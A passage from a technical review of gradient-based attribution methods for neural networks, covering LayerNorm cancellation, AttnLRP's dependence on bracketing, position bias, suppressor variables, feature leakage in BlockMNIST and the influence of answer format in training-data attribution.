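The same issue arises with numbers. Llama 3.2, a family of language models from Meta, has a single token for every number from 10 to 99. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote time series as two-digit numbers, so that each measurement had one score. A tokeniser that split 45 into 4 and 5 would have produced separate scores for the tens and the units.

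### Why normalisation makes scores cancel

LayerNorm, a standard layer in transformers, subtracts the mean of a vector's numbers and divides the result by their standard deviation. Doubling the vector therefore leaves the result unchanged. If the rest of the network sees the vector only after this step, then f(λx) = f(x) for every positive λ. Differentiating both sides with respect to λ at λ = 1 gives

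Σ x_i · g_i(x) = 0

For a ReLU network without biases, the same calculation gave f(x) instead of 0, which made Gradient × Input complete.

A function with two inputs shows the cancellation. Let f(x) = x₁/|x|, where |x| is the length of the vector. At (3, 4) the length is 5 and the output is 0.6. The slopes are

- ∂f/∂x₁ = x₂²/|x|³ = 16/125 = 0.128
- ∂f/∂x₂ = −x₁x₂/|x|³ = −12/125 = −0.096

Multiplying by the inputs gives 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero. Both slopes are correct, and increasing both inputs by 1% does leave the output unchanged. But if the two inputs were a token's embedding, the signed sum of these products would be zero however much the token mattered.

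The gradient norm doesn't cancel, but it shrinks as the embedding gets longer. Doubling the embedding from (3, 4) to (6, 8) leaves the output at 0.6 but halves the gradient norm from 0.16 to 0.08. A token with a short embedding can therefore get a high score without having more influence on the output.

Subtracting the mean has a similar effect. Adding the same amount to every number in the vector doesn't change the result, so the slopes themselves also sum to zero. Summing the raw slopes of such a token, instead of taking their norm, gives little more than rounding error.

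In practice, LayerNorm adds a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Ali and colleagues show that the total Gradient × Input score below a LayerNorm equals the total above it multiplied by

1 − Var/(ε + Var)

With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, only about one part in 100,000 remains.

BERT applies a LayerNorm immediately after adding the word, position and segment vectors, so the cancellation is nearly exact and the signed sum for each token's combined vector is almost zero. A map that uses only the word vector still shows scores, but each word's score is nearly equal and opposite to the combined score of its position and segment vectors. Taking the gradient just after this LayerNorm avoids the cancellation it causes.

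### Residual connections, attention and gates

In many newer models, normalisation is only on side branches, and a residual connection carries the original vector past them. Suppose f(x) = x₁ + x₁/|x|, where the first term is the residual path. At (3, 4) the output is 3.6, but the Gradient × Input scores add up to only 3 because the scores from the normalised branch sum to zero instead of 0.6. The scores therefore no longer cancel completely. These models usually also normalise the final vector before they compute the logits. The scores of the parts that add up to this vector cancel again, although each part can have a non-zero score.

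Attention also distorts the total. Doubling all the embeddings that enter an attention layer doubles the vectors it averages. It also quadruples the numbers that determine the attention weights, because each is a product of two embeddings, and so makes the weights more extreme. Ali and colleagues show that, as a result, the total changes by twice a covariance between these numbers and the embeddings, multiplied by the gradient at the layer's output. This term can be positive or negative, so an attention layer can get too much or too little credit. In a transformer that classified handwritten digits, the sum of the Gradient × Input scores tended to fall as the output rose.

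*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) traces these problems to multiplication and division. For f = x₁·x₂, each input gets the whole product as its score, so the total is twice the output. For f = x₁/x₂, the scores are x₁/x₂ and −x₁/x₂, so the total is zero. Transformers multiply in attention and in gated layers, where one branch scales another, and they divide in LayerNorm.

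IG should solve this, since it is complete by definition, but a baseline of zero can make its numerical approximation fail. In the example f = x₁/|x|, the output is 0.6 everywhere on the path except at the baseline. With ε = 0.00001 added under the square root, the output rises from 0 to 90% of its final value within the first 0.13% of the path. In a sum with 50 equal steps, the first gradient is taken at 2% of the path, after the rise, so the scores total about 0.0007 instead of 0.6.

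Mehri and colleagues prove that no fixed number of steps avoids this instability. Across seven vision transformers, the sum of the IG scores differed from its target by 6.2 on average, compared with 8.3 for Gradient × Input. A mask-token baseline avoids the jump because the path then runs between two non-zero vectors.

### Holding the denominator constant

Ali and colleagues correct the gradient by treating LayerNorm's denominator and the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. This doesn't change the model's predictions, and in common software it takes only a few calls to a function named "detach". In the two-number example, it means differentiating the output as x₁/5.

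| At (3, 4) | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| With a constant denominator | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Actual loss of output if we set that input to zero | 0.6 | −0.4 | |

The repaired scores add up to the output, and the score for x₁ is exact. But x₂ gets a score of zero, although changing x₂ itself to zero would raise the output from 0.6 to 1. If the two numbers are one token's embedding, the total of their repaired scores is correct, because replacing the whole vector with zeros lowers the output by 0.6. The repair therefore works better here for whole tokens than for individual numbers.

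Ali and colleagues tested the repair by starting with a sentence of "unknown word" tokens, restoring the real tokens from highest score to lowest, and recording the probability of the correct class at each step. On the film-review sentences of SST-2, the area under this curve was 0.664 for a random order and 0.847 for Gradient × Input. Treating attention weights as constants raised it to 0.855, treating LayerNorm denominators as constants raised it to 0.907, and doing both raised it to 0.908. The combination did best on all nine datasets, though on SST-2 nearly all the gain came from the LayerNorm change.

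LibraGrad makes the same two changes. It also holds the gates of activation functions constant and halves the gradient of each branch where two branches multiply. Mehri and colleagues tested it on vision models by covering the highest-scoring parts of each photograph first and measuring how much accuracy fell. LibraGrad raised the average result over seven models (higher is better) from 30.7 to 45.1 for Gradient × Input, and from 40.6 to 64.2 for FullGrad+, which adds up Gradient × Input scores from every layer and from the bias terms. The result for random scores was 25.4.

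The paper describes the improvement as universal, but its tables contain exceptions. On X-ray images, the repair lowered the deletion score of Gradient × Input from 25.5 to 21.6. On one large model, it lowered a Grad-CAM variant's score for outlining objects from 60.3 to 46.7.

Removing one repair at a time shows which matter most. These are the deletion scores for FullGrad+ on a single model, EVA2-S:

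| Repairs in use | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 71.7 |
| All except activation functions | 71.6 |
| All except multiplied branches | 67.0 |
| All except attention | 65.2 |
| All except attention and LayerNorm | 61.2 |
| All except LayerNorm | 49.9 |
| None | 48.0 |

LayerNorm matters most here too. Repairing attention without also repairing LayerNorm lowers the score from 61.2 to 49.9. The two distortions may partly offset each other, so fixing only one can make a map worse. The repairs also improved maps of MLP-Mixer, a network without attention, which supports Mehri and colleagues' view that attention isn't the underlying cause of the problem.

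### Does an altered backward pass still describe the model?

The repaired map is the exact Gradient × Input map of a different function, in which the denominators and attention weights are fixed at their values for this input. That function agrees with the model at this input but not, in general, at others. The map shows how the output divides among the tokens given those attention weights, but leaves out how the tokens influenced the weights.

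This omission can be serious. Suppose a prompt lists several people's ages and then asks for Anna's. The name in the question helps determine which age the model attends to. If the explanation method treats a layer's attention weights as constants, the name gets no credit for this in that layer, and the score goes to the age.

AttnLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, gives attention weights a share of the credit by splitting the credit for a product equally between its two factors. According to *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?*, part of the documentation for the LXT software library, this method is also equivalent to Gradient × Input with altered slopes at the activation, attention and normalisation layers. For the activation function SiLU, the library replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input. At the curve's lowest point, near −1.28, the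 true slope is 0 but the ratio is about 0.22. The altered map therefore passes credit through a neuron there, even though small changes to the neuron's input barely affect the model's output.

Another drawback of the equal split is that the attributions can depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with f = x₁·x₂·x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24 in any order.

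| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, computing (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| AttnLRP, computing x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient × Input | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Loss of output if we set that input to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 |

AttnLRP scores depend on how a product of matrices is bracketed, even though the bracketing doesn't change the result. You et al. confirmed this with two small attention networks that had the same weights and computed the same function but bracketed the product differently. Their AttnLRP maps had a correlation of 0.79, while their IG maps were identical. By the re-encoding test, the difference between the AttnLRP maps is an artefact. Holding attention weights constant doesn't fully avoid the problem, because in such a network only one bracketing produces attention weights to hold constant.

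You and colleagues also compared the methods with leave-one-out scores, which measure the change in output when one token is missing. They used BERT models fine-tuned on two collections of film reviews.

| Correlation with leave-one-out | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| IG | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.52 | 0.26 |

They conclude that passing credit through the softmax step of attention is a major source of error. The advantage in the SST column almost disappears on the longer IMDB reviews, which weakens the evidence. When they removed many tokens in order of their scores, AttnLRP did slightly better on SST (0.83) than constant weights (0.79) and the leave-one-out scores themselves (0.78). Leave-one-out is known to underrate words whose evidence is repeated elsewhere. If a review calls a film "superb" and "brilliant", removing either word may change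 little because the other remains. On Mehri and colleagues' photographs, AttnLRP scored 44.9, better than the 39.8 for Ali and colleagues' method.

Treating altered maps as gradients can be misleading. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) ranks a forecasting model's inputs by their average absolute AttnLRP score, in place of the average squared slope. For a linear model, the two rankings agree if all the inputs have the same average absolute value. But in the example f = x₁/|x|, an altered pass with a constant denominator gives x₂ a score of zero, although its slope is −0.096.

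*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations of relevance propagation for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks. Two maps attributed to the same method can therefore come from different backward passes, so it is also worth checking which version a paper used.

### Position bias when there is nothing to learn

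Word order may also produce a pattern in the maps. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested whether explanations favour certain positions even when position is irrelevant. They built three datasets of 20-token sequences with random labels, so that no model could learn to classify new examples. One dataset contained random mixtures of "table", "the" and full stops, another contained random mixtures of full stops and commas, and the third contained distinct punctuation marks in random order.

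Researchers fine-tuned BERT and the newer ModernBERT on each dataset with ten random seeds. For every test sequence, they recorded the position of the token that scored highest under each of six methods. The table gives the distance between the distribution of these positions and a uniform one, where 0 means no position bias and 1 is the maximum. LIME and SHAP estimate importance by changing the input instead of using gradients.

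| | BERT, words | BERT, stops and commas | BERT, punctuation | ModernBERT, words | ModernBERT, stops and commas | ModernBERT, punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| IG without the multiplier | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| IG | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
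| LIME | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| SHAP | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The plain gradient had the strongest bias in five of the six columns. In ModernBERT, with full stops and commas, it strongly favoured the first token. The input multiplier doesn't explain the pattern, because it reduced the plain gradient's bias in most cases but increased IG's bias in all of them.

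Kamp and colleagues' design doesn't establish whether the bias comes from the explanation methods or the models, though they conclude that it probably comes from the methods. Random labels guarantee that position carries no information about the label, but a trained network still computes some function of its input, and that function may be steeper at the first token. In that case, a larger plain gradient there would describe the model correctly. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, distance from a uniform distribution, doesn't separate bias in the methods from bias in the models.

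Comparing the ten seeds can't separate them either, because all ten networks start from the same pretrained weights and could inherit the same bias towards early tokens. Comparing six methods on one network is more informative, because any difference between their maps must come from the methods. But the methods measure different things, so a difference doesn't show that one of them is wrong. Kamp and colleagues also found that the methods that differed most from the others were usually furthest from uniform. This is expected if most methods are close to uniform, because a method far from the others is then also far from uniform.

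Counting only the top token may also exaggerate small effects. Some of the networks had an F1 score of 0.33. A classifier that always gives the same answer on two equally common classes gets this score when F1 is averaged over both classes. The output of such a network may barely depend on its input, but one token still has the highest attribution score. On the punctuation task, removing the top token barely changed the predictions on average.

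A direct test would be to swap a full stop for a comma at each position and measure how much the output changes. These swaps produce ordinary members of the dataset, so the model wouldn't be tested on unfamiliar inputs. If swaps at the first position had the largest effect, the bias would be in the model.

Kamp and colleagues also tested the models on a task they could learn, recognising whether a text described causes and effects. Each text contained three sentences, and the dataset included all six orders. The models scored above 0.98, and the bias towards particular sentences was mostly small, with BERT slightly favouring the last one. The plain gradient no longer stood out from the other methods. The strong bias in the artificial tasks may therefore be specific to networks that have learned no useful signal, although three sentence positions are a much coarser measure than 20 token positions.

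### High scores at the first tokens

Early tokens also get high scores in large language models because these models often direct a lot of attention to the first few tokens, whatever those tokens mean. This behaviour is known as an attention sink. Liu and colleagues found that a zero baseline greatly exaggerates the attention sink's effect on integrated gradients (IG).

One experiment compared explanations of why a Llama model predicted "liberal" in a sentence that mentioned Columbia. The gradient norm at the actual input highlighted "Columbia", while IG gave most of its score to the start of the sentence. Near the baseline, the gradients along the IG path were very large and fell off roughly exponentially with distance from the first token. Further along the path, words such as "and" often scored highest. "Columbia" stood out only near the actual input.

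Normalisation may explain why the gradients near the baseline were so large. If a function doesn't change when we rescale its input, its slope at 5% of the path is 20 times its slope at the end. With 20 equal steps, the first step would supply about 28% of the sum. A real model is somewhat sensitive to scale because of its residual connections and ε, but the same mechanism gives more weight to the part of the path where the input least resembles text.

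The early scores on that path come mostly from the baseline. High scores for early tokens can also appear at the real input, where they are true slopes of the model. Liu and colleagues saw such scores when a model continued a series of random numbers. We can distinguish the two cases by plotting the gradient at the real input next to the IG map.

### Explaining a whole distribution over next words

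A language model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and several continuations may be equally good, so Liu and colleagues offer three choices of output to explain. Let y be the model's final vector after normalisation and W the matrix that turns it into logits. Each choice defines a direction v in the space of y, and a token's score is the norm of the gradient of v·y, with v held fixed.

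- **Semantic Scope** uses the row of W for one chosen token, which gives the ordinary gradient norm of that token's logit.
- **Fisher Scope** uses the direction in which a small change of y alters the whole probability distribution most.
- **Temperature Scope** uses the direction of y itself, so it measures what changes the length of y. A longer y makes the distribution more sharply peaked.

Unlike the gradient of a single logit, Fisher Scope stays the same if we change W so that every logit gains the same term.

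Temperature Scope's scores depend on how the network is written. The final normalisation layer gives every vector the same length (apart from ε) and then multiplies each number by a learned factor. We can move these factors into W without changing any prediction. The vector y that enters W then has almost constant length, so Temperature Scope gives every token a score of almost zero. The usual form of the network gives non-zero scores only because the learned factors differ.

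Liu and colleagues tested the methods on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using stories with a missing last word and German–English translations. They replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. The numbers below are for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and more negative is better.

| | Stories | Translations |
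|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| IG | −0.69 | −0.61 |
| Gradient × Input | −1.12 | −0.77 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.16 | −0.78 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.17 | −0.76 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.17 | −0.80 |

The best of the three Scopes significantly beat the better of IG and Gradient × Input in 10 of 12 comparisons. Most of the gaps are small compared with the distance from a random order. On translations with Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), IG was clearly better. Liu and colleagues used the norm of the products for IG and Gradient × Input, so the results don't show how the Scopes compare with signed sums.

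Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that slopes alone miss too much. Their score for token i is

M_i × (½·S_i + ½·I_i)

M_i measures how much attention leads from the token to the prediction position, taking into account the size of the vectors that attention passes on. S_i measures curvature, or how quickly the slopes change as the token's embedding moves. I_i is the change in the predicted distribution when the token is masked.

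They argue for using curvature because a function can be nearly flat at the input and still change a great deal further away. Their example is log(1 + eᶻ) for very negative z, but the curvature there is as small as the slope. At z = −10, both are about 0.000045. Raising z to 0 increases the output by 0.69, while the slope predicts an increase of 0.0005, and slope and curvature together predict 0.003. In this example, only the masking term could capture the effect.

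HETA far outperformed nine other methods in tests that disturb the input according to each method's attribution scores. For GPT-J on one dataset, it reached 10.3 on one measure, compared with 2.05 for the next best method. Part of this advantage is unsurprising because HETA, unlike IG, has already masked every token and measured the result.

Another result is hard to interpret. Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 paragraphs, each joining a story passage to a science passage that contained the answer to a question. Their measure subtracts the share of the score that falls on the story from the share on the relevant science text. A difference between two shares can't exceed 1, but the paper reports values of 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA, so the published numbers must use a different scale from the one the paper defines.

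HETA also requires a lot of computation. It needs a separate run of the model for every masked token and a curvature calculation, which the researchers limited to the last six layers of a 70-billion-parameter model. Each of Liu and colleagues' methods needs one backward pass, which took 0.027 seconds in their example.

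## Correlated features and formats in the dataset

A network that fits its training data well learns which features vary together and where the useful ones tend to appear, and its gradients reflect both. A gradient map can therefore describe the model accurately and still mislead someone who reads it as a description of the task.

### A suppressor variable worked by hand

Suppose one sensor records x₁ = y + n, where y is the signal we want to predict (+1 or −1) and n is normally distributed noise with variance 4. A second sensor records only the noise, so x₂ = n. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses this kind of example, with a heartbeat that masks a brain signal in one channel and is recorded alone in another.

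The sign of x₁ gives the right answer about 69% of the time, and x₂ alone is no better than chance. But x₁ − x₂ = y, so a model that subtracts the second sensor's reading from the first is always right. The second sensor is a suppressor variable, useful only for cancelling the noise in the first.

The table shows three inputs with y = 1.

| Noise | Input (x₁, x₂) | Gradient | Gradient × Input | Output |
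|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | (4, 3) | (1, −1) | (4, −3) | 1 |
| −2 | (−1, −2) | (1, −1) | (−1, 2) | 1 |

The gradient has the same magnitude for both sensors. In the last row, Gradient × Input gives a negative score to the sensor with the signal and a positive score to the sensor without it. IG with the average input (0, 0) as its baseline gives the same scores.

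A suppressor can have the largest weight. In another example from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, the two classes have means of 1.5 and −1.5 in the first channel, and both have a mean of 0 in the second. The noise has a variance of 1.02 in the first channel and 0.15 in the second, with a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. We calculate that a classifier using only the first channel would be correct in 93% of cases, one using only the second in 50%, and one using both in 99%.

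The features can also be moments in time. A classifier that detects the brain's response to a stimulus may subtract the activity before the stimulus from the activity after it. The earlier interval then gets a large weight, although it contains no response.

### From weights to patterns

Haufe and colleagues explain the problem by distinguishing two kinds of model. A backward model calculates the signal from the measurements, as a classifier does. A forward model describes how the signal shows up in the measurements:

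x = a·y + noise

The vector a is the activation pattern. In the two-sensor example it is (1, 0), because the signal appears only in the first sensor. For a linear model with a single output, they convert weights into a pattern with

a_j = Cov(x_j, f(x)) / Var(f(x))

This works because least-squares fitting gives w = Σ⁻¹ Cov(x, y), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. The suppressor gets its weight from the inverse, and multiplying w by Σ removes that weight. In the example, Σ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), so Σw = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0).

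Brain researchers use this conversion. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings*, for instance, applies it to linear decoders to find which areas of the cortex contributed to the decoders' decisions.

The pattern is not a better map of the model, however. For a least-squares fit, Σw equals Cov(x, y), which we can calculate without training a model at all. Applying the formula to a model that ignores the second sensor makes the difference clear:

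| Model | Weights | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| x₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 0.8) |

The pattern assigns x₂ a value of 0 in the first model, which uses it, and 0.8 in the second, which ignores it. In the second model, x₂ is still positively correlated with the output because both contain the noise.

### Which methods give suppressors a score

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores for a more general version of the example. The noise in the two features has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, and the best classifier weights the informative feature and the suppressor in the ratio 1 to −c·s₁/s₂. With c = 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative feature's.

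They find that gradients, IG, LIME and SHAP all give the suppressor a non-zero score. (Their formula for IG wrongly contains squared inputs, but their conclusion still holds unless the suppressor equals its baseline.) The methods that give it zero all use the statistics of the data. One of them, the feature importance ranking measure (FIRM), scores a feature by how much the average output varies with that feature's value.

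Removing features does not expose a suppressor either. In the two-sensor example, replacing x₂ with zero raises the mean squared error from 0 to 4, and replacing x₁ with zero raises it to 5. A deletion test would therefore rate the two sensors as almost equally important.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) tested the methods on artificial images in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. They generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8×8 pixels. The class affects pixels in the upper left and lower left corners, while a distractor unrelated to the class affects the upper left and upper right. A linear classifier can use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left.

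Wilming, Budding and colleagues counted every score in the right half as an error. When the signal was strong enough for almost perfect classification, activation patterns and FIRM found the correct pixels almost perfectly. Gradients, LIME and LRP also marked the upper right corner. LRP scored that corner higher than the lower left corner, where the signal is free of the distractor. LIME reached only about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

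This benchmark scores a map by how the data were generated, so a method that reported the classifier's weights exactly would be marked down. The highest-scoring methods also provide little information about individual predictions. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend activation patterns to neural networks, did best on individual images, but their maps looked much like their averages over the dataset and barely resembled the image being explained.

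### The reply that the score is right about the model

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) turn the criticism into a requirement called the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives a feature a significant score only when that feature is statistically related to the target. They argue that most uses of explanations depend on this property, including checking models against expert knowledge and finding causes of disease.

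Their example is a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure tends to rise with age, so a model may need age to judge whether a reading is unusual. To put numbers on this, suppose the typical pressure is 100 + 0.5 × age and the model's risk score is

pressure − 0.5 × age − 100

A 60-year-old with a blood pressure of 140 scores 10. The gradient for age is −0.5, which a doctor might take to mean that growing older protects against the disease.

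Whether this model's score changes with age depends on whether blood pressure changes too. If a clerk enters the patient's age as 40 instead of 60, the score rises from 10 to 20. But if the patient really were 40 and still 10 above the typical pressure for that age, the reading would be 130 and the score would stay at 10. The gradient describes the first case, in which age changes and the other inputs stay fixed.

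That is the right question for someone debugging the model or checking its sensitivity to faulty data. Wilming and colleagues accept that such scores can help with debugging, but consider them insufficient without knowledge of the training data. The question can also matter for fairness. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues point out that a high score for a protected attribute such as sex may only mean that the model is using it to remove irrelevant variation. But the model still gives different predictions for a man and a woman whose other measurements are identical, and a regulator may want to know that.

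The statistical association property also excludes too much. Suppose the target is 1 when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is on half the time, independently of the other. Neither switch alone is related to the target, so neither could receive a score under this property, although together they determine the target. Wilming, Budding and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with images, where the information about the class may lie in how pixels vary together.

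Nobody knows how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. Wilming, Budding and colleagues expect the frequency to vary between fields and recommend simulations with realistic data for each application. For a linear model, comparing the weights with the activation pattern is a quick way to look for suppressors, because a feature with a large weight and a pattern value near zero is probably one.

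### Retraining on the highest-scoring pixels

Correlations can mislead in images too, even when each pixel is informative in some pictures. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, test the common assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Their test, DiffROAR, has three steps:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients.
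2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image and another that keeps only the bottom k%, with all other pixels set to zero.
3. Train a new network on each copy and subtract the accuracy for the bottom pixels from the accuracy for the top pixels.

A positive result supports the assumption, and random rankings give zero on average. Retraining matters because the original network was never trained on images with most of their pixels missing.

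| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | Two hidden layers | Positive | Positive and clearly higher |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | Two hidden layers | No better than random | Positive |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | ResNet50 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet in ten groups | ResNet18 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |

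On CIFAR-10, the result for DenseNet121, another architecture, was about −5 percentage points at k = 20% after ordinary training and about 15 after adversarial training.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the gradients of ordinary networks can grossly violate the assumption. But DiffROAR measures how much information the pixels carry about the label, not how strongly the original network responds to them. In the brain-signal example with weights of 1 and 2, the gradient ranks the suppressor first. Keeping only that channel gives 50% accuracy, and keeping only the other gives 93%, so DiffROAR would be −43 percentage points even though the gradient is exactly right.

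Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes retrained networks learn the same features as the original, and that it is uninformative if all features carry the same information.

### One informative block and one empty block

To avoid these problems, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which pixels were informative. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, called the null block, contains the same square pattern in every image. The digit is at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

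Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy. Setting the null block to zero left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks evidently relied on the digit. Yet the gradients of the ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradients were showing where digits appear in other images, which they call feature leakage. To test this, they trained ordinary networks on a version of the dataset with the digit always at the top. The gradients then marked the digit and left the null block mostly dark. The map for an image with its digit at the top can therefore depend on where the digits are in the rest of the training set.

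The marks in the null block do not appear to be left over from the random initial weights. On four ordinary image datasets, Shah and colleagues found almost no correlation between gradients before and after training (−0.002 to 0.009). No training image has a digit in both blocks, but training on the other images still shapes the slopes here, so they are not arbitrary like those of one-hot DNA.

### Why the network responds to an empty position

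Shah and colleagues explain leakage with a simpler dataset. In its smallest version, each input has ten positions. One of the first five contains the label, +1 or −1, and all the others contain 0. The proof concerns a very wide network with one hidden layer, which approaches a maximum-margin classifier if training converges. Such a classifier keeps its least certain correct answer as far from zero as possible for a given total size of the weights.

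They prove that such a classifier exists whose gradient has the same size at all five possible label positions and is zero at the other five. On the training data, the classifier in their proof computes a multiple of

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

Adding the empty positions does no harm because they contain 0, and the network never has to work out which position holds the label.

Adding everything up also gives a larger margin for the same total weight. From the formulas in the proof, the margin of this classifier is about 0.20. A network could instead have a separate detector for each position that is active only when that position is occupied. The network's gradient would then mark only the occupied position, but with the same total weight its margin would be at most 0.05.

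For the input (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), the gradient over the five positions is proportional to (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). This is correct, because putting a 1 in any empty position would raise the output. Shah and colleagues accept that the gradients in the null block of BlockMNIST reflect such hypothetical changes. But they object that people use gradient maps to see what mattered in the actual image, and may conclude that the square pattern was important.

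Gradient × Input gives (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) here, which answers that question. It works because zero in this example means that nothing is there. In BlockMNIST the null block contains ink, so multiplying by the input does not remove the block from the explanation. Shah and colleagues found that IG, LRP, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad also marked the null block, as did covering small patches of the image and measuring the change in output.

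Adversarial training makes the summing strategy fail. If an attacker can change every position by 0.35, the sum can shift by 5 × 0.35 = 1.75, which is more than the label contributes. A robust network needs detectors that don't respond to small values. In experiments with attacks of this size, the gradients of robust networks singled out the occupied position.

For the robust case, Shah and colleagues offer only a conjecture about the best classifier when the attack size is close to 0.5. The weights they propose can't be right for five positions. Their detectors respond to values above ⅓, so an attack of 0.45 at every position would activate the four wrong detectors strongly enough to reverse the answer. Detectors with a threshold of ½ would withstand the same attack, so the general explanation can still hold.

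### Answer format and task in training-data attribution

A similar confusion affects gradients with respect to a language model's weights, which researchers use to trace how training examples influence the model. If the loss gradients of two examples point in similar directions, training on one should also reduce the loss on the other. TracIn, a basic method of this kind, adds up the inner products of the two gradients at several stages of training.

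Some researchers think gradient similarity identifies examples that need the same skills, while others think it mainly reflects the answer format. Ordinary benchmarks can't settle the question because their content and format are correlated. Tests of factual knowledge, for example, tend to be multiple choice, so both views predict that their questions will have similar gradients.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*. They took five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and the output of computer programs. They rewrote each in seven answer formats, which fall into three classes:

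- a binary judgement (True/False or Yes/No);
- a choice of four options, labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4;
- an answer in JSON, a structured data format.

This gave 35 datasets. For each pair, Kim and colleagues compared the gradients of 64 examples from one dataset with those of 64 from the other and averaged the cosine similarities. They corrected for noise by dividing this average by √(c_A·c_B), where c_A and c_B are the average similarities within each dataset. If two datasets have an average similarity of 0.04 with each other and 0.10 within each, the corrected value is 0.4.

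| Corrected similarity | Same class of format | Different class of format |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | High | Near 0 |
| Different task | Near 0.4 | −0.001 on average |

Sharing a format raises the similarity even when the tasks differ, while sharing only a task has almost no effect. Format had the larger effect in models from several families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from early pretraining to the finished chat models.

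Kim and colleagues excluded the tables that convert between tokens and vectors from the gradient to prevent shared answer tokens from driving the result. This does not fully remove the tokens' influence, because the error signal still passes through the output table on its way to the other weights. The same-format comparisons are better evidence that shared tokens do not drive the result, because they include pairs such as A–D and 1–4, which have no answer labels in common.

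The result concerns averages over whole datasets. The method treats anything specific to one question as noise, so content could still affect which individual examples are most similar within a format. The study also covers only English questions and three classes of format, one of which has only one member.

The same design would work for attribution maps of images. If the boats in a set of photographs are always on water, we can't tell whether a map depends on the boat or the water. We can if we also have photographs of boats on land and of water without boats.

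Kim and colleagues then examined LESS, a method that selects fine-tuning examples whose gradients resemble those of a target benchmark. LESS had selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples for each of three targets. The table shows how common each target's own format was in the pool and among the selected examples. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Target and its format | Share of the pool | Over-representation | Approximate share of the selection |
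|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 0.9% | 3.7 times | 3% |
| BBH, step-by-step reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 times | 8% |
| TydiQA, short answers | 25.1% | 1.9 times | 48% |

LESS over-selected the target's format each time, but for MMLU and BBH most of the selected examples still had a different format. The pool also has the original confound, because its multiple-choice questions may resemble MMLU in content as well as form. The preference for the target's format is not necessarily a fault, since Kim and colleagues note that training on examples in that format often improves benchmark scores. They suggest rewriting the whole pool in one format and repeating the selection, which would show whether LESS then chooses examples by content and whether the resulting model performs better.

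## Tests that replace the model's weights

We can test whether a map depends on what a network has learned by undoing the learning and computing the map again. Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea, and researchers now use them widely to accept or reject explanation methods. The outcome also depends on the task, which layers lose their training and how we measure the similarity of two maps, and critics have objected to the tests for each of these reasons.

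### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight randomisation test starts from a trained network and its map for one image:

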